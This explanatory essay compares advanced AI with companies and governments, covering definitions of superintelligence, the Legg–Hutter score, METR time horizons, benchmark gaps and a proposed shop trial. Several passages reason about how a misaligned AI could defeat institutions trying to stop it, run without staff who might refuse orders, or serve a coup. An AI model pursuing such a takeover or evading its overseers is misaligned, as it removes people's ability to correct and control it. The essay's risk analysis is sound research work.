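These are all differences in competence. Yudkowsky's list also includes differences in power and motive, which need separate arguments. Companies face rivals, governments and trading partners of similar ability, and the law can punish their managers personally. If a chief executive had a competitor murdered, the shareholders would get much of the benefit and the chief executive would go to prison. Companies also depend on people with ordinary human interests, and even a tobacco company's staff might resist a plan that would kill them.

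The paperclip maximiser wouldn't balk, but only because of the goal Yudkowsky gave it. Arbital's list gives good reasons to expect that an AI could become more capable than a company, but much weaker reasons to expect it to be more hostile.

Companies can also buy AI, which may close some of the gap in competence. An early version of the argument about companies, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked on AI risk, that the brains in an organisation have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post replies that organisations own warehouses full of computers too. Miles deliberately leaves companies that use AI out of his comparison, because including them would make the question circular. But companies now normally use AI, and Grace argues that an advanced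 AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools.

### Does a company have to be flawless to count?

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky gives another reason to deny that companies are superintelligences. He says they aren't "efficient", which roughly means that outsiders can predict their mistakes. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive who investors had long thought was bad at the job.

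Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the discussion below the article. He accepts that a company may not be a superintelligence in this sense, but he doesn't think this affects how people use the analogy. He says very few arguments about superintelligence require an AI to be smarter than people in every way. They usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways, and he doesn't think the safety problem suddenly changes when an AI becomes smarter in every way.

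He thinks people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation than when they picture an idealised human, though he likes neither picture much. Founders who want an organisation to keep serving its purpose after they leave have a problem much like alignment, and he expects many solutions for AI would work for organisations too. He still considers the AI problem much more important.

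Yudkowsky replied that we should expect a mind with enough cognitive power to be efficient, and that the concept of efficiency helps to separate real superintelligence from much weaker things such as companies. He may be right, but Christiano's point seems stronger on catastrophic risk. To defeat the institutions that might stop it, an AI has to be better than they are at the things that decide the contest, but it can make plenty of visible mistakes elsewhere, as powerful companies and governments do.

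### Grace's factor of a hundred thousand

Grace's second objection is about where human power comes from. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because he has the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, along with banks, the internet and other ways to coordinate with millions of strangers, not because he is cleverer than Alice.

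Cleverness doesn't make an enormous difference within one society either, since geniuses today use much the same phones and hospitals as everyone else. Grace argues that an AI twice as smart as any human could just buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone, rather than getting technology that was twice as good.

Her main example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people spent several years building the first atomic bombs. It took that much work even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. She argues that if a new weapon takes a hundred thousand people to make, expecting a mind somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

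This is a serious problem for any version of the risk argument that compares AI with the best individuals, as Carlsmith's does. A factor of a hundred thousand overstates the gap in thinking, though, because most of the project's workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and far fewer were scientists. The gap in physical work might be harder to close, because software can't do construction work.

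Grace also notes an exception. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, the first AI to solve a 10 has outperformed all of humanity at that task while being only slightly better than the best person. AI has now done something like this with its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which answered a question no mathematician had answered and which Genewein and colleagues include in their list of achievements. A weapons programme has no single hardest step of this kind, so a brilliant insight wouldn't finish it.

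### One mind or a population

Grace's factor applies to one AI working alone. The earlier estimate, based on Alibaba's Qwen3, suggested that the computing used to train a model could run roughly 70,000 copies of it for a year, which is close to the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Those copies couldn't have replaced the project's scientists, let alone its builders. But if a model were as good as an expert, its developer could run many copies of it almost as soon as it had the first one.

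Genewein and colleagues draw up a table of advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve:

| Advantage | What it would mean for an organisation |
|---|---|
| Exact copying | A copy has the original's memories as well as its skills, so a new "employee" needs no training |
| Shared experience | What one instance learns can go directly into the training of the others |
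| Faster thinking | More computing can speed up each instance or let it explore more ideas at once |
| Faster reading and writing | Current models can take in several books in seconds |
| Larger memory | Models already memorise large parts of the internet |
| Freedom from one body | An AI can move to better hardware, or stop and resume later |

A human company has no equivalent to most of these. When its best engineer retires, she takes much of what she knows with her, and her replacement may need years to catch up. An AI organisation (a group of AI agents with different roles working on a shared task) could save an equally skilled agent and run twenty copies of it the next day. Genewein and colleagues therefore allow that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances.

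The table lists what digital systems can do in principle, but it doesn't measure how much these abilities would help. The report also notes that brains may use energy more efficiently, and that watching a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always teach a learner to make its own. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people developed rich ideas about the world and one another because they communicate so slowly, and that machines might never need to develop such ideas. Perfect cooperation among AI agents is still an assumption, and only experiments with groups of them can test it.

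Grace accepts much of this. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, and she concedes that a group of them might make great progress. She thinks the danger depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

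It is less clear how much a larger population would achieve. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated from unpublished data that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed the way science is organised, since researchers can't read or even hear about most of what others produce. Others thought earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said each of their experiments had to be much harder than the last.

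Digital minds could largely avoid the first problem, because they can read everything and share what they learn, but they would face the second just as people do. If the second problem is the main reason for the decline, a million artificial scientists might produce much less than a million times the work of one.

### What has kept companies in check

Of the three things that Grace thinks might hold companies back, an AI organisation would most clearly lack their dependence on people. It might have no employees who could refuse an order or talk to a journalist. That would remove a safeguard that works even when a company's goals are bad, though it wouldn't in itself give the AI organisation bad goals.

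Limited intelligence is a less permanent restraint. On work that can't be split up among people, companies perform only about as well as their best people, and AI has already passed that level in chess, Go and some mathematics. We don't yet know whether it will do so in corporate or military strategy.

A million copies of one model might act more coherently than any human workforce. But they might also work for thousands of customers who want different things and would notice if their own agents started working for someone else. In that case, the AIs would check one another much as companies do now.

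The history of companies shows that an organisation can be far more capable than any individual, and have goals that don't quite match the public's, without destroying the world. The history of governments is less comforting. But in both cases people did the work, and other people of about the same ability could object. We can't assume that the same record would continue in a company that had replaced its staff, its managers and eventually its board with AI, even if its name and products stayed the same.

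## How could "better than human institutions" be defined?

Suppose a company replaced all its staff with AI. To judge whether it had become more capable than its human rivals, someone would have to choose the tasks, the rivals, the time limit and the tools each side could use. Published definitions of superintelligence differ so much on these points that one system could meet some definitions and fail others.

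Bostrom's definition, as quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to extend human thinking, describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This leaves most of the choices open, including how large a margin counts as "greatly" and whether human performance includes that of a thousand people working together.

### The Legg–Hutter score

The most exact definition is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, began with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a number by imagining an agent that plays every game a computer could run, and adding up how well it does. In their longer account, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the score is:

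Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be a program, a person pressing buttons or, in principle, a company.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions, such as a game of chess. Each response includes a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
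- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

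Suppose only two environments exist. One is a game from the 2006 paper in which the agent presses 0 or 1 and gets a reward equal to the number it pressed (scaled here so that the total can't exceed 1). The other is chess. We'll pretend that the shortest programs for them are 3 bits and 10 bits long, although real ones would be much longer. A child who learns quickly but plays chess badly competes with a chess computer that can do almost nothing else:

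| Environment | Weight | Child's expected reward | Chess computer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The child scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/1,024, or about 0.113. The computer scores 0.1/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.013, so the child's score is about eight times as high. For the same reason, *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, below a very basic program that learns from experience. The score also avoids Patel's problem with Stalin, because all agents face the same environments and none starts out in command of a state.

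By this definition, an AI is better than an institution if it scores higher. But the comparison can't be exact, because no program can calculate K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. If a different language swapped our two program lengths, the chess computer would have the higher score, by nearly five to one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, for any single environment, some choice of language makes that environment determine almost the whole score. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for very capable agents, but they admit the problem has no elegant solution yet.

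The weights are a worse problem for comparing institutions. A program that described malaria in West Africa would be enormous, and every ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand. The World Health Organization's real work would hardly affect its score, and an AI could outscore it by being slightly better at button games. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of tasks too broad could limit it to those of current and future human interest. That would help, but somebody would have to choose the tasks.

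### Twenty thousand experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score only as a rough scale. Their own, more concrete standard is that an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must be able to do this in virtually every field, and perhaps ten times faster than the experts.

If there are 20,000 experts, they put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the AI has one year to beat them. At 2,000 hours per person-year, the experts work 400 million hours. A copy of an AI can run day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, so about 46,000 copies thinking at human speed could put in the same hours in one year. That is fewer than the 70,000 copies in the earlier estimate for Qwen3.

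If each copy were as good as an expert, finding enough working hours wouldn't be the main difficulty. The copies would still have to coordinate as well as the experts do and get a better result. Some work also can't be done ten times faster. If a trial has to follow patients for eight years to see whether a drug prevents dementia, an ASI would have to wait too, unless it could simulate the patients accurately.

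The experts are an idealised group, so the baseline is the best that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a team of the ideal size. At chess, for example, a group of 20,000 could let Magnus Carlsen play alone instead of voting on each move. Real research fields fall short of this ideal because laboratories duplicate one another's work and keep promising results to themselves. An AI could therefore outperform every existing research field and still not qualify as an ASI.

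*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, varies the group size and time limit. It defines a "(t,n)-AGI" as a system that beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. An AI would have to be a (1 year, 50)-AGI to outperform the best possible charity with 50 staff over a year. The post's standard for superintelligence is (1 year, 8 billion), or all of humanity working for a year. That is 40,000 times as many person-years as Genewein and colleagues' experts put in, though the last few billion people would add very little on most tasks.

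### Technology from 2010

The experts have to use old technology because better tools make people more capable. If an AI had to beat people who had the latest tools, every advance in AI would also raise the standard it had to meet. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task.

Setting the date at 2010 rules this out. Researchers then had fast computers and the internet but no useful language models, and Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years wouldn't be enough to get from there to an ASI. History supports this judgment, since the best-known language model at the end of 2020 was GPT-3, which could write passable essays but often got simple arithmetic wrong.

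Measuring AI against institutions as they were on a fixed date makes results from different years comparable, much as constant prices do for wages. But the AI is then competing with versions of those institutions that no longer exist. An AI might easily beat a drug company as it was in 2010 and lose to the same company today, because the company's chemists now use AI too.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar question about self-driving cars. It considers a driver with modern safety aids a more informative comparison than a driver with none, because most people now drive with some of these aids. It suggests that whether the people being compared with an AI may use AI themselves should depend on the task.

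Genewein and colleagues also offer an alternative that needs no date, called human obsolescence, which an AI reaches when adding humans no longer improves the result. For example, we could have an AI plan one malaria campaign alone and another with help from doctors, and see whether the doctors improved the result.

This standard can mislead in both directions. A mediocre system that ignored all advice would pass, while a system far better than the World Health Organization would fail if doctors could improve its plan by 1%. But the standard does identify when an organisation has little reason to keep its staff, and so may lose the safeguard they provide.

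### Levels of AI

Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, rate an AI by comparing it with people. From Level 2 up, they compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is judged against that of fluent adults.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
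| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | In the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

This scheme classes a general AI at Level 5 as an ASI. But it compares AI only with individuals, so a Level 5 AI might still be less capable than a company like Boeing. Morris and colleagues usefully separate competence from power by rating what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since deployment also depends on laws and social attitudes.

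The scheme doesn't specify which tasks count or how many an AI must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats every system as either "narrow" or "general", and propose five degrees of breadth instead. Their objection matters for comparing AI with institutions because an AI could be excellent at science, persuasion and strategy but not good at most other things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the scheme, adds that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance.

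*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a clearer standard: a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall but 0% for storing new long-term memories, an ability that any organisation with a ten-year plan needs. The standard deliberately excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an AI could match a company.

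OpenAI's own scale ends with organisations. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels, which Bloomberg had reported: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A spokesperson said OpenAI had shared the levels with employees at a company meeting (Fortune, 2024). An AI at the top level "can do the work of an organization". This description doesn't specify what kind of organisation, and a three-person bakery is much easier to replace than a defence ministry. It also doesn't require the AI to do the work better than the organisation does.

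*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires an AI at its top level to beat teams of experts in every group of tasks, with both sides given the same tasks, equipment and spending limits. In each group, the AI's average lead must be at least a set number of standard errors, for example 2. The standard error measures how far chance could have shifted the result.

Suppose the AI averages 80 points over 25 tasks, the experts average 74, and the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 15/√25, or 3, so the AI's 6-point lead is twice the standard error and just passes. With 2,500 tasks the standard error would fall to 0.3, and a lead of only 0.6 points would count as "significant". The top level also requires the AI to keep improving itself, which excludes a system that outperforms everyone but never changes.

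### Mistakes nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's concept of efficiency, which he used to deny that companies are superintelligences, doesn't rely on a score at all. Arbital defines it relative to an observer, such as a person or an institution, and within a particular domain:

- An AI is *epistemically* efficient if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong.
- An AI is *instrumentally* efficient if the observer can't think of a plan that would serve the AI's goals better than its own plan.

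An efficient AI can still make mistakes. It might not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but if we could tell in advance that its estimate would be 10% too high, it should have been able to make the same correction itself. Stock markets come close to epistemic efficiency over short periods. Share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which large company's shares will rise by 10% next month.

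For plans, the nearest comparison is a chess program playing an ordinary person. If the program makes a move that looks stupid, the person should assume the move is good for a reason they haven't seen. Yudkowsky wrote that even the best chess programs hadn't reached this standard against human experts, who might still sometimes find a better move.

To pass this test against every institution, an AI would have to be efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, so a single predictable mistake would disqualify it. For example, an AI whose inflation forecasts were always exactly half a percentage point too high would be much more accurate than a central bank whose forecasts missed by two points in either direction. But the bank's economists could predict the AI's error, so the AI wouldn't be efficient relative to the bank.

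An AI can meet this definition with any motive and little power, because the definition depends on how well the AI's plan serves its own goals, given the options it has. For example, an efficient AI might want only to win at chess and might not have a bank account.

### Domains, resources and time

Most definitions of ASI require an AI to be better at nearly everything. Bostrom's superpowers and Carlsmith's "advanced capability" require it to be better only at abilities that bring power, such as research, persuasion and strategy. This seems right for questions about risk, because an AI that could outwit an intelligence service would be just as dangerous if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

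The definitions also disagree about whether resources should count. Legg and Hutter leave them out, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* also sets computing costs aside, and predicts that an AI that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computers.

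Requiring equal resources can change whether an AI counts as better than an institution. Suppose an AI designs a better battery than a laboratory with a budget of $10 million, but uses $1 billion of computing to do it. The AI is better under a definition that allows unlimited resources, but not under one that requires equal resources. If the cost of a fixed piece of AI work keeps falling fourfold a year, the same design work will cost less than the laboratory's budget within four years.

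The time limit can also decide the winner. *Universal Intelligence* gives an example in which one agent earns a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, with an average reward of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Similarly, a new AI might raise less money than an established charity in its first few months but more over five years.

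### One system, eight definitions

A hypothetical AI called Plover outperforms any single organisation at scientific research, engineering, persuasion, strategy and hacking, even if the organisation has the same budget and the best AI other than Plover. At most other office work, it is about as good as the median professional. It always underestimates how long building work takes by about 10%, and engineers who use it know this. Its medical research goes slightly better when doctors comment on it.

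| Definition | Does Plover pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Legg–Hutter score than any institution | Nobody can tell | Nobody can calculate the scores exactly |
| Outperforms tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | No | It would have to do so in virtually every field |
| Adding humans no longer improves the result | No | Doctors still improve its medical research |
| Level 5 general AI | No | It is no better than the median professional at most tasks |
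| Can do the work of an organisation | Yes | It could replace a research laboratory |
| Beats teams of experts in every group of tasks | No | Teams of experts beat it at ordinary office work |
| Efficient relative to all of humanity | No | Engineers can predict its mistakes about building work |
| Carlsmith's advanced capability | Yes | It beats the best humans at tasks that bring power |

In Morris and colleagues' scheme, Plover is only a Level 2 general AI. They expect the risks below Level 3 to come mostly from human actions, such as misuse, and existential risk to become a concern mainly at Levels 4 and 5. Plover would be far more dangerous than its level suggests. But they allow for systems with uneven abilities and warn that the order in which an AI acquires skills may matter. For example, an AI might be dangerous if it became strong at chemical engineering before it became strong at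 ethical reasoning.

### What the risk argument needs

If the danger is that a misaligned AI takes control, the best definition covers only the abilities that would decide a contest between the AI and the institutions trying to stop it. Plover's weakness at ordinary office work wouldn't matter. The definition also compares the AI with institutions as they are now, rather than as they were in 2010, because a police force under attack would use the AI tools it has.

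Plover might still lose, because it is better than any one organisation but not necessarily better than all of them together. For an AI between Plover's level and Bostrom's superpowers, the outcome would depend on whether governments and companies worked together and how soon they noticed the threat.

An AI at roughly the top level of OpenAI's scale might be enough for a leader planning a coup, because it could replace the leader's own staff and soldiers.

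An AI that surpasses people in only one field might be enough to produce one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin. Bostrom also describes "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far surpass people in one field and can't work outside it. An AI of this kind that could design a deadly virus would not meet any general definition of ASI. Developers therefore set some of their danger thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

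## How could a test compare an AI with an institution?

Once developers have set a danger threshold for one ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, they know roughly which tasks to test. Comparing an AI with a whole institution is harder, because most benchmarks leave out much of what makes an institution's work difficult. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often have to find out what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether they did it well.

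### Technical and organisational difficulty

After two companies merge, someone in human resources has to work out the official service date for a group of employees. This is easy once she has the facts, but they are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and several former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, some of the information is confidential, and a deadline is close, so it matters whom she asks first.

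Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Harder than the Task* to separate two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find these things or get them from other people. A task can have a lot of one and little of the other. An engineering problem with a complete specification may be technically very hard. A nurse giving a routine dose has an easy task but must wait for a doctor to order the drug and a pharmacist to check it.

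The paper lists six sources of organisational difficulty and looks for them in 522 prominent benchmarks, which come from industry indexes, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and AI companies' own reports. Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) claim to include any of the six, and about half of those include just one. The table gives the count for each, with an example from a shop:

| Source of difficulty | Example | Benchmarks that claim to include it |
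|---|---|---|
| Scattered or conflicting information | The invoice and the delivery note disagree | 66 |
| Changing circumstances | A rival opens across the street | 45 |
| Other people's interests | A supplier wants a higher price | 44 |
| Timing | The ice cream has to arrive before the heatwave | 34 |
| Authority | Only the owner can sign the lease | 27 |
| Dependence on other tasks | The sale can't start until the stock arrives | 19 |

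Even these counts overstate what the benchmarks cover. The agent needs something that a colleague knows in only 4 of the 66 benchmarks with scattered information. More often, it has to reconcile documents it already has. All 27 benchmarks that deal with authority cover only formal authority, often as a written policy, and none covers the influence people have because they know more than their boss.

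Coverage is improving. A third of the benchmarks published in 2026 include at least one of the six, compared with 1 of 49 from before 2023. Benchmarks can also measure organisational difficulty directly. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compares an agent that fixes a problem alone with one that has to guide the customer through part of the repair, and agents succeed much less often in the second case.

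Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, a company that could benefit commercially if AI developers decided they needed new benchmarks. One of them also created τ²-bench. A language model did the counting, and it mostly read the papers that describe the benchmarks rather than the tasks themselves, so it probably missed some cases. But even if it missed fifty, about two-thirds of prominent benchmarks would still include none of the six.

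### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to express AI ability in human terms comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

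1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, it takes an average (the geometric mean) of their successful times, and for the rest it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent tries each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
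4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of success on a 40-hour task, 80% on a 10-hour task and 20% on a 160-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% for each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

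By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member. METR then warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

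METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if errors in the human times were as large as the differences between people, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

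The trend also comes from tasks that a computer can check. METR's update includes some tasks that need judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-written designs useful, though newer models came much closer than models from a year earlier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

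### Why expert hours don't add up to an organisation

Fifty full-time staff at a charity work about 100,000 hours a year in total. If an AI has a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, its horizon will reach 100,000 hours in less than three and a half years. The AI might still be unable to replace the charity then, or it might be able to do so sooner.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Much of a charity's work similarly consists of short jobs, such as letters, phone calls and invoices, many of which an AI with a one-hour horizon could handle. But these jobs affect one another. If the events team schedules a fundraiser for the same week as the Christmas appeal, someone has to notice that both are asking the same donors for money.

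It is also impossible to time one person on a 100,000-hour task, since working 2,000 hours a year for 40 years adds up to only 80,000 hours. A scale based on one expert's time therefore can't extend to all the work a mid-sized charity does in a year.

METR's experts also start each task with little background, like new employees or freelancers. A fundraising director who has known the main donors for ten years may do in an hour what would take a newcomer a week.

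Finally, the horizon doesn't measure whether agents catch each other's mistakes. If a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody corrects any errors, the whole project has only an 11% chance of success. Organisations do better because people catch each other's errors, as when someone in accounts queries an unusual invoice. A group of AI agents might do the same, but we can't find out by testing one agent on one task.

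Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more general objection that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like the degrees on a thermometer. A benchmark can usually rank two systems, but it can't measure how much better one is. A direct contest avoids this problem because its results, such as money raised or patients cured, are already in units the institution cares about.

### When the AI is better than the judges

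Experts could also grade the AI's work against an organisation's. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim explains why this stops working once the AI is better than the experts.

He imagines someone in 1970 tracking the progress of chess programs. Grandmasters could grade the programs' moves, and for decades those grades would have ranked the programs well. By the late 1990s the grades would have started to become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters liked were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Go experts would likewise have given a low grade to AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol.

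The problem doesn't arise in chess, where programs can play each other, or in mathematics, where people can check proofs they could not have found. In other fields, we may have to wait for the outcome. An AI might detect a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan, and the radiologists would record a false alarm. If the patient fell ill a year later, someone could correct the score, but Manheim doubts that anyone would.

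Treatment is even harder to test, because if an AI recommended a drug that doctors thought was dangerous, they would refuse to give it, and nobody would find out whether the AI was right. The test can also limit how well an AI can do. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but because they keep to the speed limit, we can't tell whether they would stay safer at much higher speeds. The speed limit hides some of their headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance at a task.

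Expert judges are still useful while AI is worse than they are, as it was when METR's staff graded the evaluation designs. Manheim's problem is often less serious for comparisons with institutions than for medical advice, because many institutions compete with one another for results that can be measured without judges. A panel of fundraisers might misjudge an AI's Christmas appeal, but the amount the appeal raised wouldn't depend on their opinion. The problem remains where an institution's results take decades to appear, as they can in basic science.

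### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a scientific test with a known answer. In the version reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as AGI.

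An ordinary language model can't take the test, because its training data already covers Einstein's work. Disguising the names doesn't solve this. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a small OpenAI model had to identify which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical cases and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, with disguised ones. But even with disguised names, it got special relativity right every time, because the formula was still recognisable.

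The developers would therefore have to train a new model on old text and check that the text included nothing written later, such as a modern preface to a Victorian textbook. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows how to do this check. It includes a set of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and if a model with a 1913 cutoff can answer questions about events after 1913, later text has leaked into its training data. Even a model with no leaks might fail only because it had too little training text, since far less text survives from before 1911 than the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

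The testers could also give away too much. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are getting very good at working out what follows from premises but have no mechanism for inventing new ones. With the 1911 cutoff, the AI could read one of the most important premises, because Einstein had published in 1907 the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations.

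A hobbyist has tried a similar test with older physics. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, the model produced occasional bits of physics but no real derivation. This is weak evidence about what a leading developer would find, because a hobbyist can't train a model on the same scale.

Even if an AI clearly passed, the test would mainly compare it with one person, Einstein. He had help with the mathematics but did most of the work himself, while the astronomers who tested his theory during the 1919 eclipse needed expeditions to Brazil and West Africa. The test may be more useful for interpreting other results. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI could rediscover old theories but not find comparable new ones, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test. In that case, human physicists would have the same difficulty.

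### A trial with shops

A better way to compare an AI with an organisation is to give both the same job and randomly assign which one does it in each place, as in a drug trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of this kind, in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

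That pilot compared two AIs, each working with a person, but a similar design could compare an AI organisation with a human one. For example, a chain of convenience shops could choose branches too far apart to compete with each other and randomly assign some of them to AI agents. The agents would decide what to stock, set prices, schedule staff and deal with missed deliveries. The other branches would keep their human managers and the head-office buyers and accountants who support them.

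The testers fix these rules before the trial starts:

| | Rule for both groups |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Profit after all costs, with an adjustment for unsold stock, unpaid bills and worn-out equipment |
| Budget | $200,000 per shop at the start, which has to cover management, advice and computing as well as stock and wages |
| Legal limits | The same licences and the same tax, employment and food-safety laws. A lawyer signs anything that only a person can sign, but gives no business advice |
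| Duration | One year, so that every shop goes through Christmas and the summer |
| Tools | Any ordinary software, including AI, except that only the AI group can use the system under test |
| Physical work | The same number of shop assistants, on the same pay |

The rules on budget, law and physical work give both sides the same options, so the result depends as far as possible on competence. The human managers can use ordinary AI, so the comparison is with shops as they are now. The testers could add a third group without AI if they want a baseline that stays the same from year to year.

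### How many shops would it take?

We would learn almost nothing from comparing one shop in each group, because a new bus stop or a broken freezer can easily affect profits more than good management does. The number of shops needed depends on how much profits vary and how small a difference the testers want to detect. The following numbers are illustrative.

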